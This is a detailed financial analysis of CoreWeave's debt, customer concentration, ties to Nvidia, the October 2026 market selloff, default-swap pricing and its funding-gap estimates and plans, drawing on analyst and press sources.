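CoreWeave used to depend on a few customers. Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus. CoreWeave told shareholders that a single customer made up 85% of its backlog at the start of 2025, but that none made up more than 35% by the end of that year. The largest customer could therefore have owed up to $23 billion in future payments, several times CoreWeave's 2025 revenue.

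CoreWeave does not publish a full breakdown by customer, so outsiders can't calculate exact shares for Microsoft, Meta or Anthropic. More is public about OpenAI, which committed in its first agreement, signed in March 2025, to pay up to $11.9 billion through October 2030, according to a passage from CoreWeave's annual report on the wiki page *Primary documents*. Further agreements raised the maximum to $22.4 billion by September 2025. That would have been 40% of the backlog at the time, above the 35% limit CoreWeave reported, so the company probably did not count the full maximum.

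Investment-grade customers made up more than 60% of the backlog in September 2025, according to the financial data site Alpha Spread's summary of CoreWeave's results call. AI laboratories without an investment-grade rating, including OpenAI and the startup Poolside, therefore accounted for less than 40%, or at most about $22 billion. The same share of the September 2026 backlog would be up to $53 billion, though the mix may have changed.

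OpenAI loses money and needs investors to keep funding it, so it could run short of cash before its contracts end. CoreWeave acknowledges in its annual report that large customers might not pay. Its lenders allow for this risk by lending less against contracts with customers that lack an investment-grade rating, including the leading AI laboratories, as Cape Fear Advisors notes.

If one AI lab failed while chips were scarce, CoreWeave could probably rent its chips to another customer, perhaps at a higher price. But a lab as large as OpenAI would be most likely to fail when investors had lost confidence in AI. Other labs would also be cutting back, and CoreWeave would have to find new customers in a much weaker market. Microsoft and Meta would still have to pay under their existing contracts, but they would have less reason to renew them.

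### What happens when contracts end

Renewals matter because CoreWeave's data-centre leases outlast its customer contracts. The leases run for 12 to 15 years, according to Measured AI's analysis of landlords' filings, which Cape Fear Advisors cites. On a 15-year lease, CoreWeave might have to find customers three times, and buy new chips at least once or twice. A glut of data centres, which worries Jordan Chalfin of CreditSights, could make any of those renewals difficult.

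CoreWeave's liabilities for operating leases, which it uses for most of its data centres, rose from $8.2 billion to $10.1 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). The company can end the lease at some sites, but it would still have to pay for the rest.

Some customers may also need CoreWeave for only a few years. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?*, argues that large technology companies rent from neoclouds because their own data centres aren't finished. Amazon, for instance, asked a Mississippi power company in April 2023 for electricity within about 20 months, but transformers took 48 months to arrive. Such shortages bring business to companies that already have powered buildings. As the large companies finish their own data centres, they could let their CoreWeave contracts lapse, even if demand for AI stays strong.

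CoreWeave gave its most direct answer to these worries in November 2026. Intrator said contracts for more than 130,000 GPUs would end in 2027 and for about 170,000 more in 2028, and that customers were already competing for them. The company described the 2027 chips as paid off, so new rent from them would not have to go toward the loans used to buy them. It also said prices for older chips had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter.

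The headline of 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026) goes too far. Intrator described a "robust pipeline" of interested customers, which is weaker than signed contracts. The size of the opportunity is easier to check. A year has 8,760 hours, so for every dollar an hour that customers pay per chip:

130,000 × 8,760 × $1 = about $1.1 billion a year

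If customers rented every chip around the clock at $2 an hour, the 2027 chips would bring in about $2.3 billion a year before electricity and other running costs, and all 300,000 would bring in about $5.3 billion. The income would help the parent company, but CoreWeave has nearly $11 billion of principal due in 2027, and many of the chips will be under their old contracts for part of that year.

A rise of 30% to 50% in one quarter also doesn't show whether the new contracts will bring in more than the old ones. Many of the expiring contracts probably date from around 2023, when AI chips were also scarce and expensive. It would be more useful for lenders to compare the prices in those contracts with what customers will pay in 2027.

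CoreWeave charges more than $40 million a year per megawatt of power on shorter contracts, compared with $20 million to $25 million on four- and five-year contracts. If it could charge $40 million a year on a three-year contract, it would collect $120 million per megawatt, slightly more than the $112.5 million from a five-year contract at $22.5 million a year. CoreWeave could therefore collect more from the shorter contract even if the chips earned nothing after it ended.

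On those numbers, the five-year loan backed by three-year contracts looks less risky than the two-year gap suggests. However, the $40 million price may apply only to contracts much shorter than three years. With a one-year contract at that price, CoreWeave would need a new customer long before it had recovered the cost of the chips.

Both prices are far above CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, which worked out at roughly $8 million per megawatt in use. Part of the increase must reflect newer chips, which do more work with the same power but cost more, so much of the extra revenue will go towards paying for them.

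All these prices come from CoreWeave, which benefits when investors expect higher rents. They fit with the shortage it described in August, when Intrator said its capacity was "sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*). But a shortage in 2026 or a good round of renewals in 2027 would be weak evidence about rents in the 2030s, when CoreWeave will still be paying for many of the same buildings.

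### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and customer

Nvidia is CoreWeave's main chip supplier, so it benefits directly when CoreWeave borrows to expand. It also owns about 10% of CoreWeave's shares but has only about 4% of the votes, because the founders' shares carry ten votes each. Nvidia still has much more influence than those votes alone would give it, because CoreWeave needs its chips.

Nvidia bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares in January 2026, at $87.20 each. Unlike the founders' sales, this purchase brought money into the company, which received $1.985 billion after costs. By 15 October, those shares were worth about a fifth less than Nvidia had paid.

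Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing. Nvidia buys shares from CoreWeave, CoreWeave spends money on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the chip sales as revenue. The sales are real, but because Nvidia has helped pay for them, they may overstate how much customers would buy without its help. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, which rents chips from CoreWeave, so some of Nvidia's money can reach CoreWeave through OpenAI.

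CoreWeave has also used its own shares to win business. In March 2025 it issued about 9 million shares, worth $350 million, to a "strategic customer" as an incentive to sign a contract. The customer was OpenAI, which signed its first agreement with CoreWeave that month. The shares were in effect a discount that CoreWeave's other shareholders paid for.

Nvidia's January investment equalled about a quarter of the $7.7 billion in cash that CoreWeave spent on property and equipment in the first quarter, but only about 5% of the capital expenditure planned for the whole year. CoreWeave has raised far more from lenders, and Microsoft and Meta can pay their bills without Nvidia's help. Circular financing therefore explains only a small part of CoreWeave's growth, unless others lend because of Nvidia's support.

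Nvidia could afford to do much more. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors calculates what it would cost Nvidia to cover the part of a chip purchase that lenders won't finance. The calculation implies that Nvidia earns about $75 of gross profit on every $100 of chips it sells. If lenders provide $90, covering the other $10 would take about 13% of that profit. For a weaker customer, lenders provide $75, and covering the other $25 would take a third of the profit. Nvidia would still make a good profit, so it has a reason to help a struggling customer keep buying.

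### The $6.3 billion agreement on unsold capacity

Nvidia has also agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to anyone else. The agreement, which CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025, has an initial value of $6.3 billion and runs until 13 April 2032. Nvidia has to buy only if CoreWeave meets standards for delivery and availability, according to the business news site Verdict. The agreement therefore doesn't protect CoreWeave against late data centres or faulty equipment.

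Nvidia's $6.3 billion commitment, spread evenly over its life, is a little under $1 billion a year, or about 7% of the revenue CoreWeave expects for 2026. If CoreWeave found no new customers for the 130,000 chips coming off contract in 2027, that annual amount would pay for them at about 84 cents an hour each. The commitment would help in a mild downturn, but it could not replace a customer the size of OpenAI, whose first agreement alone is worth nearly twice as much. It also expires years before many of the data-centre leases do.

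The agreement may reassure lenders even though it does not guarantee CoreWeave's debts, because any payments from Nvidia would come from a very profitable company when CoreWeave badly needed cash. Nvidia presented the deal as a way to secure computing power. It said that large data centres take a long time to build and that the agreement guarantees capacity will be in place when needed (Bloomberg, *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion*, 2025). Nvidia uses a lot of computing power for its own research, so both explanations could be true.

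### Does CoreWeave need Nvidia's help?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that CoreWeave needed no financial support from Nvidia. On 15 October he added that "their cost of capital is actually decreasing." This is true of CoreWeave's average cost of debt but not of its latest chip loan, and the cost of new loans matters a lot to a company that has to keep borrowing.

CoreWeave can raise money from others, and borrowed $2.6 billion against chips in August. But Nvidia had bought $2 billion of its shares only nine months before Huang spoke, and had placed a large order in the 2025 listing when demand was weak. Huang also had good reason to play down any need for help. Nvidia would lose money on its CoreWeave shares if investors thought the company was in trouble, and investors might start to doubt Nvidia's own sales if they thought it had to support its customers financially.

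## How share, bond and swap prices moved in October 2026

CoreWeave's shares lost a quarter of their value in the week ending 16 October 2026. Investors also sold the company's unsecured notes, which had already been falling for weeks, and paid record prices to insure against its default. The largest one-day fall in the shares, 15.46%, came on Wednesday 14 October, before Bloomberg published its total for the founders' sales.

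### From the AI selloff to the October lows

Burns reports that AI shares began to fall around the world on 7 October, as investors worried about the economy and how much technology companies were spending. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies' shares, fell for six trading days in a row, starting that day. Firmus, an Australian neocloud backed by Nvidia, shelved its stock market listing within three days of starting to market it.

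CoreWeave had its worst days the following week. Ehsan gives the closing prices for 9 and 16 October and the size of the two big falls, and KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses* gives the rise on 15 October. Starred figures are calculated from the others.

| Date | Closing price | Change | News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friday 9 October | $82.08 | | |
| Tuesday 13 October | about $77.80* | −5% in two days* | Heavy selling of CoreWeave's notes |
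| Wednesday 14 October | about $65.80* | −15.46% | High US inflation figure; McBee's interview about insurers |
| Thursday 15 October | $69.69 | +5.9% | Nvidia's chief executive and Deutsche Bank defend CoreWeave |
| Friday 16 October | $61.39 | −11.91% | Report on the founders' sales |
| Monday 19 October | about $61.10* | −0.4% | Goldman Sachs upgrade; Microsoft cancels a UK deal |

An inflation figure published early on Wednesday was worse than investors had expected. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly rose above 5.30%. Higher interest rates hurt most companies, especially one that borrows as much as CoreWeave.

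The same day, co-founder Brannin McBee told the Financial Times that CoreWeave was seeking "unlimited" money from insurers, as 董 reports. Insurers invest huge sums, mostly in investment-grade debt, so CoreWeave could hope to sell them more loans like the $8.5 billion one backed by a Meta contract. Such loans would let the company borrow cheaply, but they would also give more lenders a claim on its chips and contracts ahead of the holders of its unsecured notes. The remarks raised fears of another large round of borrowing and added to the selling, according to 鲍 (2026), in *“股债双杀”的CoreWeave*.

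Chief executive Michael Intrator sent staff a memo that day saying that there would be times when "the market misunderstands and acts irrationally".

CoreWeave's shares closed 5.9% higher on Thursday, though some reports published early that day give the impression that they kept falling. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) says they were down 6% before the market opened. Deutsche Bank had called the selloff a buying opportunity, arguing that demand for AI computing still exceeded supply. Bond investors were less reassured. The yield on CoreWeave's notes due in 2031 briefly passed 16% on Thursday, and the cost of insuring its debt reached a new record.

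The shares then lost 11.91% on Friday, which made it their worst week since November 2025.

The notes recovered a little on Monday 19 October, when Goldman upgraded the shares, but bad news from the UK and South Korea soon pushed them to new lows. Microsoft cancelled a UK data-centre deal on Monday, hurting the listing plans of Nscale, another neocloud. On Tuesday Elice Group, a South Korean neocloud, fell more than 32% on its first day of trading, even though investors had ordered almost 400 times as many shares as were on offer. Elice had set its price on 6 October, the day before the worldwide selloff began, so part of its fall was probably a reaction to the previous two weeks of bad news. A portfolio manager told Burns that "a few weeks ago, these small, overseas events wouldn't have meant much".

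At $61.39, CoreWeave's shares were two-thirds below their peak. According to 董, they rose about 359% from their $40 listing price within three months, which puts the peak at about $184, in June 2025. They had already lost nearly half that value by 9 June 2026, when they closed at $98.50. A more recent slide in neocloud shares began that month. Even after the October fall, CoreWeave's shares were 53% above the listing price.

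### Did the founders' sales cause the fall?

News of the $3.3 billion total cannot have caused the fall on 14 October, because Bloomberg valued the shares the founders had sold at the closing price on 15 October. 董 is therefore wrong to write that the shares fell 15.46% after the news.

The founders sold shares over nine and a half months in 2026, although 董 writes that they sold heavily in the week CoreWeave's credit risk hit a record.

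The report may have contributed to the 11.91% fall on 16 October, although most of its information was old by then. CoreWeave and its rival Nebius were the two worst performers in the Nasdaq-100 that day. Over the week, CoreWeave fell 25.2%, compared with 24.8% for a basket of neocloud shares that Goldman tracks, according to 张 in *AI信贷压力浮出水面*. The basket presumably includes CoreWeave, which would bring the two figures closer together. Still, if the founders' sales had been a major cause, CoreWeave should have done clearly worse than its rivals.

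BCA Research, an investment research firm, blamed the inflation figure. It called CoreWeave's business "a highly indebted play on future data center demand", which made it more sensitive to interest rates than other technology companies. This probably explains some of Wednesday's selling. But government bond yields fell back by the end of the day as investors looked for safer investments, and CoreWeave's shares still closed down more than 15%. Phillips and Peck call the immediate cause "tough to pinpoint".

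The inflation figure and McBee's interview both came out before the market opened, so their effects on the share price can't be separated. By about 7 a.m. in New York, the Chinese news site that carries 董's article had published a story on CoreWeave's plans for insurers, and the story's headline mentioned a yield of nearly 15% on CoreWeave's debt. Much of the fall in the notes' price therefore came before investors could react to either piece of news.

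KSL reports that the notes due in 2031 were on course for their fifth weekly fall in a row and lost only about 3 cents on the dollar that week. Yields of 15% to 16% correspond to a price of roughly 79 to 82 cents, so the notes must have started the week at 82 to 85 cents, already 15 to 18 cents below face value.

Bond investors had been worried about CoreWeave since mid-September, a month before the report on the founders. In September the company sold $4.2 billion of convertible notes, and Rothschild Redburn gave the shares a sell rating. The amount CoreWeave was borrowing as interest rates rose explains when investors began to worry much better than the founders' sales do.

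### What the swap prices implied

A credit default swap (CDS) works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. On 15 October the spread on a five-year CoreWeave swap reached 1,194.5 basis points, or 11.945%, so insuring $10 million of its debt cost about $1.2 million a year.

The chance of default implied by the spread is the one at which the swap's seller would break even. If CoreWeave's debt were worth 40 cents on the dollar after a default, the usual assumption for unsecured debt, the seller would have to pay $6 million. With premiums of $1.1945 million a year, the seller would break even if the chance of default were about 20% a year.

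With a constant risk of default, the chance over several years is:

Chance of default = 1 − exp(−spread × years ÷ (1 − recovery))

"Recovery" is the fraction of the debt that lenders get back, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. For CoreWeave at the record spread:

1 − exp(−0.11945 × 5 ÷ 0.6) = 63%

The answer depends a lot on the recovery assumption:

| Lenders recover | Implied chance of default within five years |
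| --- | --- |
| 20% | 53% |
| 40% | 63% |
| 60% | 78% |

For a given swap premium, a higher assumed recovery implies a higher chance of default. If lenders recover more, the swap seller pays out less on each default, so the same premium makes sense only if defaults are more common. CoreWeave's unsecured noteholders could recover less than 40%, because so many other lenders have first claim on the chips and contracts. In that case, the 53% figure would be more accurate.

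Press reports gave similar default probabilities but different swap spreads. BNN Bloomberg reported a default chance of nearly 63% and a spread of around 1,000 basis points, which implies only 57% if recovery is 40%. 张 also reported about 63%, but with a spread of 1,117 basis points, which implies 61%. The 63% figure fits the record spread best. According to BNN Bloomberg, the implied chance had been about 30% a year earlier. That corresponds to a spread of roughly 430 basis points, so the cost of insuring the debt had nearly tripled.

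These figures overstate CoreWeave's expected chance of default, because sellers of swaps charge more than they need to break even. They do so because the risk is large and CoreWeave is most likely to default when AI companies in general are in trouble and the sellers' other investments are also losing money. If half of the record spread was payment for bearing risk, the expected chance of default would be 39%, not 63%. The half is only an illustration, since nobody can observe how the spread divides.

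Demand for the swaps may have raised their price further. DiMauro (2026) reports in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* that investors were buying them on both CoreWeave and Oracle. 张 reports that Goldman described CoreWeave as a barometer for the whole market. Investors who own a lot of AI shares can buy CoreWeave swaps to protect against a general slump in AI, whatever they think of the company.

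A 16% yield on the notes was about 11 percentage points more than US government bonds paid, close to the swap spread. Both prices include the same payment for risk, so the notes' yields don't independently confirm the 63%.

### Unsecured notes and secured loans

Lenders with a claim on CoreWeave's chips and contracts lost very little in October compared with the unsecured noteholders. The prices below are from Burns, in cents per dollar of debt. Those for the notes are their lows around 20 October, and those for the delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs) are from about 22 October:

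| Debt | Price | Recent change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.75% notes due 2031, unsecured | 79.25, yielding about 16% | above 83 on 19 October |
| 9.625% notes due 2032, unsecured | 77.5, yielding 15.7% | down 3.25 |
| DDTL 5.5, secured, shorter contracts | 97.75 to 98.75 | down about 3 since 1 October |
| DDTL 5.0, secured | 99 to 99.5 | fell below 100 the week before |
| DDTL 4.0, secured, investment grade | 98.5 to 99.5 | down about 1 |

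Only a small part of the gap arises because the secured lenders get their principal back sooner, so a rise in the return that investors demand lowers the price of their loans by less. The yield on the 2031 notes was about six percentage points above their interest rate. If lenders had demanded six points more on DDTL 5.5, its price would have dropped by more than 10 cents, assuming equal monthly repayments.

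Investors evidently expected the secured lenders to get nearly all their money back even if CoreWeave itself got into serious trouble. They worried about whether the parent company could repay its own notes or refinance them at an interest rate it could afford. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked speculative borrowing "that will need to be refinanced at punishingly high rates".

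Loans like these trade less often than bonds, so their prices can be slow to reflect bad news. The decline in DDTL 4.0 is weak evidence of worry about CoreWeave, since nearly half of the loan has a fixed interest rate and would lose value whenever government bond yields rose. The fall in DDTL 5.5 is stronger evidence because it was the largest of the three and that loan is backed by shorter contracts.

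The prices made it much harder for CoreWeave to borrow without pledging assets. Grant Nachman, who runs the investment firm Shorecliff, told 鲍 that at those prices a large unsecured deal for a neocloud would be prohibitively expensive or impossible. He thought new lenders would probably insist on collateral and stronger legal protections.

### Effects on other borrowers

CoreWeave's landlords depend on its rent to repay their own debts. One of them, Applied Digital, sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds in June to pay for a data centre that CoreWeave would use. It paid 7% interest, down from 10% the previous November, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). Lenders were becoming more comfortable with CoreWeave as a tenant.

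In October, bonds tied to the data-centre companies Tract, Prime and Cipher Digital fell to their lowest prices since they were issued, 鲍 reports. The average price in a sample of junk bonds that finance data centres fell from 101.5 cents on the dollar in June to 94.7 cents in October, according to 张.

That fall of about 7 cents is much smaller than the loss on CoreWeave's own notes. The owner of a finished building with a power supply has a good chance of finding another tenant while such buildings are scarce. The average also includes sites unrelated to CoreWeave. Higher interest rates would have reduced all these prices somewhat.

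New borrowers also had to pay more. JPMorgan and Goldman had to improve the terms of a $5 billion loan they were arranging for Volta Infrastructure, an AI cloud start-up, to attract lenders. The final yield was above 11%, matching the highest so far for a loan of this kind.

Among larger companies, Oracle was the worst affected. The spread on its credit default swaps rose by 30 to 40 basis points during the week and reached a record of 300 basis points in October. If creditors would recover 40% of what they are owed in a default, a spread of 300 implies a 22% chance of default within five years, about a third of the chance implied for CoreWeave.

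The rest of the credit market hardly moved. On 13 and 14 October, the extra yield that investors demanded on AI companies' junk bonds rose by 25 basis points, but it rose by only 2 basis points on other junk bonds. The extra yield on investment-grade bonds rose by about 3 basis points over the week.

Investors also bought swaps on insurers, which had bought a lot of data-centre debt during the year. McBee's plan relied on insurers for "unlimited" money, but other investors were already nervous about how much those insurers had lent to the AI industry.

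Private credit consists of loans that investment funds make directly, without a bank or a public bond sale. A Reuters report of 16 October, quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), described CoreWeave as one of the largest borrowers linking private credit to AI. The investment firm Carlyle estimated that private credit could provide roughly $1 trillion for AI infrastructure. Carlyle advised lenders to limit how much they put into the sector before building accelerated further, because software lending had already shown the danger of concentrating on one industry.

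James Martin, a credit strategist at the Japanese bank SMBC, was calmer, saying investors would still finance data centres that were far from completion but wanted to be paid more for it. The Volta loan supports his view, since it went ahead at a higher cost to the borrower. But F/m Investments, which runs an index-tracking fund that holds CoreWeave's unsecured notes, told Reuters it was reassessing its investments in AI infrastructure, according to EconoTimes.

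The amount of new debt was part of the problem. By mid-October, borrowers had sold $106 billion of US bonds in 2026 to finance individual projects, mostly data centres, compared with $37 billion in all of 2025. Goldman expected about $300 billion worldwide in 2027. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management said that companies' credit had not changed much in the past year, and that the problem was how much more debt was coming. If he is right, data-centre bonds could stay cheap even if CoreWeave's results improve.

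### Prices since October

CoreWeave's shares jumped after it published its third-quarter results on 10 November. Scott puts the rise at 18%, while other reports give 25%, probably because they measured it at different times. Scott notes that bond investors were much less enthusiastic.

The shares did not hold their gains. They fell about 12% on Friday 4 December, leaving them about 75% below their June 2025 peak and 56% below the $109 a share that Jane Street paid in April, according to 金融界's *前一笔投资已亏56%，华尔街量化巨头为何再砸30亿美元押注CoreWeave？* (2026). Those figures imply a price of $46 to $48 in early December, more than a fifth below the close on 16 October and within $10 of the listing price.

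## How large the funding gap is and how CoreWeave plans to fill it

A company's funding gap is the money it still has to find to carry out its plans:

Funding gap = planned spending + interest + debt repayments − cash from operations before interest − customer prepayments − money already arranged

In October 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated CoreWeave's funding gap at about $23 billion. A day later, the research firm Bernstein estimated it at $76 billion. The estimates differ because Bernstein thinks CoreWeave needs more money in total, and Goldman assumes that customers will pay for much of the equipment in advance.

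CoreWeave's own plan, published on 10 November, is to rely on customers, suppliers and loans backed by chips for funding, and not to issue unsecured notes. By 6 December it had priced a large new loan on good terms, but had not reported receiving the $9 billion it expects from customers by February.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The estimates cover different periods and tasks. 董 reports the Goldman and Bernstein figures, and 卜 (2026) reports the Deutsche Bank figure in *高盛上调CoreWeave至“买入”*. Visible Alpha collects analysts' forecasts.

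| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs | $23 billion | new debt needed to deliver the $129 billion backlog of August 2026 |
| Deutsche Bank | about $35 billion | the next 12 to 18 months |
| Visible Alpha average | $71 billion | negative free cash flow, 2026 to 2028 |
| Bernstein | $76 billion | money needed to deliver existing contracts |

According to 董, Goldman starts with $60 billion of capital expenditure. It assumes that chip-backed loans can cover 80% of that, or $48 billion, and that CoreWeave has already arranged nearly $11 billion of those loans. The other $12 billion has to come from cash. Goldman counts $10.4 billion of available cash, including a bank credit line and the sale of 35 million new shares at $64 each. Without prepayments, CoreWeave would need about $37 billion of new debt and would still be $1.6 billion short of cash.

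Goldman then assumes that customers pay 20% of their contracts' value in advance, which brings in $15.7 billion. That is 20% of about $79 billion, so Goldman presumably applied it only to contracts that CoreWeave has yet to start serving. The two calculations compare as follows, with a star for figures calculated from the others:

| In billions | Goldman | Bernstein | Difference* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
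| Money needed | $60 | $85 | $25 |
| Financing already arranged | −$10.6 | −$9 | $1.6 |
| Available cash | −$10.4 | – | $10.4 |
| Customer prepayments | −$15.7 | – | $15.7 |
| **Left to find** | **$23.3*** | **$76** | **$52.7** |

Goldman's own total is $22.9 billion, and rounding probably explains the small difference. Nearly half of the disagreement is about how much money CoreWeave needs, and most of the rest is about prepayments and cash. Bernstein describes its $85 billion as money to be raised, so that figure may already be net of some prepayments. In that case, the two firms disagree even more about spending.

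Part of the extra $25 billion is probably for maintaining and replacing equipment. Bernstein expects capital expenditure of $52.5 billion in 2027, including about $6 billion for maintenance, and $43.5 billion if CoreWeave signs no new contracts. By that forecast, signing no new contracts would save only $9 billion, because CoreWeave has already promised so much computing power.

Bernstein also doubts that customers will pay in advance when CoreWeave's bonds yield more than 15%. Goldman acknowledges that the proportion customers prepay fell over the previous six months, but argues that CoreWeave can raise it again when borrowing is difficult. The November plan partly supports Goldman's view, since $9 billion is more than half of the prepayments Goldman assumed. But some of that money may come from contracts signed after August, which CoreWeave will need to buy more chips to serve.

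Goldman's count of $2 billion from the bank credit line is reasonable, even though CoreWeave had already drawn $1.2 billion of the $2.5 billion limit, because Goldman starts from the cash CoreWeave had in June, when it had drawn nothing. The share sale is a bigger problem, because Goldman's price of $64 a share was above the market price even in October.

Goldman's $23 billion figure covers only the August backlog. Its forecasts show debt rising by about twice that, $46.6 billion, in 2027 and 2028, but they cover everything CoreWeave does in those years, including contracts it has yet to sign. 董 also argues that the forecasts contradict the $23 billion figure. Both can be right, because they cover different things, but the $23 billion figure is a poor guide to how much CoreWeave will borrow.

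Goldman's forecast of total cash use is close to other analysts'. The bank expects negative free cash flow of $28.2 billion in each of 2026 and 2027 and $15.8 billion in 2028, or $72.2 billion altogether. Deutsche Bank's estimate works out at $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion a month, and the Visible Alpha average at about $2 billion a month.

These free cash flow figures already include interest and prepayments, but not debt repayments. Analysts expect CoreWeave to use more than $27 billion of cash in 2027, according to 金融界. The nearly $11 billion of principal due that year would bring the total to about $38 billion. By early December, the company had arranged some of this money, including a new $4.35 billion loan, but it still had to find most of it.

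Goldman disclosed that it owned more than 1% of CoreWeave's shares and was helping to manage a forthcoming sale of the company's securities. This financial interest is a reason to examine the assumptions in Goldman's calculation closely, but not to dismiss the calculation, because readers can check each step.

### The third-quarter results

Dina reports that CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion beat the $3.55 billion analysts expected. Its net loss grew to $709 million from $110 million a year earlier, and its interest costs rose to $846 million from $310 million. The company expects to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter, at least $200 million more than in the third.

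CoreWeave also raised its 2026 revenue forecast from a range of $12.4 billion to $13.2 billion to a range of $13 billion to $13.3 billion. It plans capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion for the year. It aims to have more than 1.85 gigawatts of power in use by the end of December, up from 1.5 gigawatts in the second quarter.

Free cash flow for the quarter was about minus $7.5 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub. Customers paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advance, more than its total cash flow from operations. Without those payments, its operations would have used more cash than they brought in, even before any spending on new equipment.

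The November plan is a big change from how CoreWeave funded itself earlier in the year. The middle column below uses figures that Cape Fear Advisors took from the company's quarterly report. Debt figures are after repayments.

| Source of money | January to September 2026 | November plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer prepayments | $3.5 billion | about $9 billion within three months |
| Chip-backed loans | $8.0 billion | more loans, covering 70% to 100% of equipment costs |
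| Parent's ordinary and convertible notes | $14.5 billion | under $5 billion through 2027 |
| Suppliers' credit and other debt | $3.4 billion* | more suppliers' credit |
| New shares | $3.0 billion | up to 35 million shares |

### Customer prepayments

CoreWeave expects the $9 billion from contracts that customers have already signed. It says customers prepaid on 70% of its deals in 2026, in some cases for the whole value of the contract. Even so, $9 billion in three months would be more than two and a half times what the company collected in the first nine months of the year. That money would pay for about three months of building at the average rate planned for 2026.

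Customer prepayments reduce both the cash CoreWeave collects later and the amount it can borrow against the contract. If a customer pays $20 of a $100 contract in advance, CoreWeave still records $100 of revenue over the contract's life but collects only $80 more in cash. Cape Fear Advisors notes that, where loan terms are public, lenders deduct upfront payments when they value contracts. Prepayments therefore partly replace chip-backed loans, and adding the two together would overstate how much CoreWeave can raise.

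Customers bear the risk that CoreWeave fails before it has provided the service. They may ask for lower prices in return, but CoreWeave doesn't publish enough to show whether they do. The most obvious threat is a late data centre, which could delay a payment or entitle a customer to a refund.

On 6 December, EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) described the $9 billion as still expected. The three-month period runs until about 10 February 2027, so the money was not yet late.

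### The new loan backed by a Meta contract

CoreWeave told investors in November that its next chip-backed loan would have an investment-grade rating and a yield of 7% to 7.5%. It priced the loan in the first week of December. A subsidiary is borrowing $4.35 billion for six years at 3 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate, a quarter of a point less than first discussed. Lenders pay 98.75 cents for each dollar of debt, so CoreWeave receives about $54 million less than it has to repay.

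Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders, according to 金融界. Demand was much weaker for the previous chip-backed loan, in August. CoreWeave first offered that loan at 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points over the benchmark and had to raise the spread to 5.5 points, The Energy Mag reports. The August loan had shorter customer contracts and a junk rating.

The new loan's rate is the one Goldman assumed in October for loans backed by Meta contracts. For loans backed by contracts with weaker customers, it assumed 6 points over the benchmark, slightly more than CoreWeave paid in August. Goldman's 10% assumption for the overall cost of new debt was far below the yield on the unsecured notes, as its critics said. But CoreWeave has since borrowed at rates close to Goldman's assumptions and has not sold any unsecured notes at the market yield.

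At 7.25%, the loan would cost about $315 million a year while CoreWeave owes the full amount. 中财网's *Meta合同支撑CoreWeave 45亿贷款测试AI融资能力* (2026) reports that the company's 2031 notes yielded about 18% in late November. At that rate, the same loan would cost about $780 million a year.

The money will buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Dalton, Georgia, which CoreWeave runs with Core Scientific, a data-centre company. The debt will probably appear on CoreWeave's balance sheet, although 金融界 writes that the structure keeps it off. CoreWeave's reported debt includes its earlier loans to subsidiaries, such as the similar $8.5 billion loan of March.

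As with the March loan, the lenders bear the risk of late delivery and have a claim on the chips and Meta's payments ahead of CoreWeave's other creditors.

CoreWeave said the loan would finance more than 90% of the equipment, so $4.35 billion supports at most about $4.8 billion of purchases. Analysts expect capital expenditure of about $46 billion in 2027, and CoreWeave would need nine or ten such loans to fund it. The number of orders suggests that investors would buy more of them. But each loan needs a contract with a customer as creditworthy as Meta, and the AI laboratories are less creditworthy.

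The successful sale helped CoreWeave's other debt. Its notes due in 2032 traded at 79.25 cents on the dollar on 3 December, up from a low of 71.75 cents the week before. The yearly cost of insuring its debt fell by more than two percentage points that week but was still more than double the June level.

### Borrowing by the parent

Finance chief Nitin Agrawal said the parent would not sell more unsecured notes through 2027 "at current yields". Intrator added that it did not need to. Agrawal expects the parent to raise less than $5 billion of new money over that period. Dina describes this as debt, but the company's wording, "raised at the parent company level", could also include share sales.

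CoreWeave's promise not to sell notes is a smaller concession than it seems. Goldman observed in October that the unsecured market had already been closed to new CoreWeave notes for months. The promise also applies only while yields are high, so the company could sell notes again if yields fell.

Existing noteholders benefit if the parent borrows less. The parent could still sell convertible notes within the $5 billion, which would shift much of the cost to shareholders.

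### Credit from hardware suppliers

CoreWeave also expects more vendor financing from its hardware partners. This financing grew in the third quarter, when the amount CoreWeave owed suppliers rose by $2.7 billion, from $4.2 billion to $6.9 billion. That increase was larger than the amount customers paid in advance that quarter.

The parent owes the money for suppliers' credit, but CoreWeave listed this credit in its plan separately from the limited amount it would raise at the parent. The $5 billion limit therefore probably excludes suppliers' credit, so the parent's debts could grow by much more than $5 billion even if CoreWeave kept to its plan.

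Suppliers lose money if CoreWeave fails, but they also profit from each sale, so they have more reason than a bank to keep lending. They would probably be less willing to lend if chips were scarce and other customers could pay in full on delivery.

### Selling new shares

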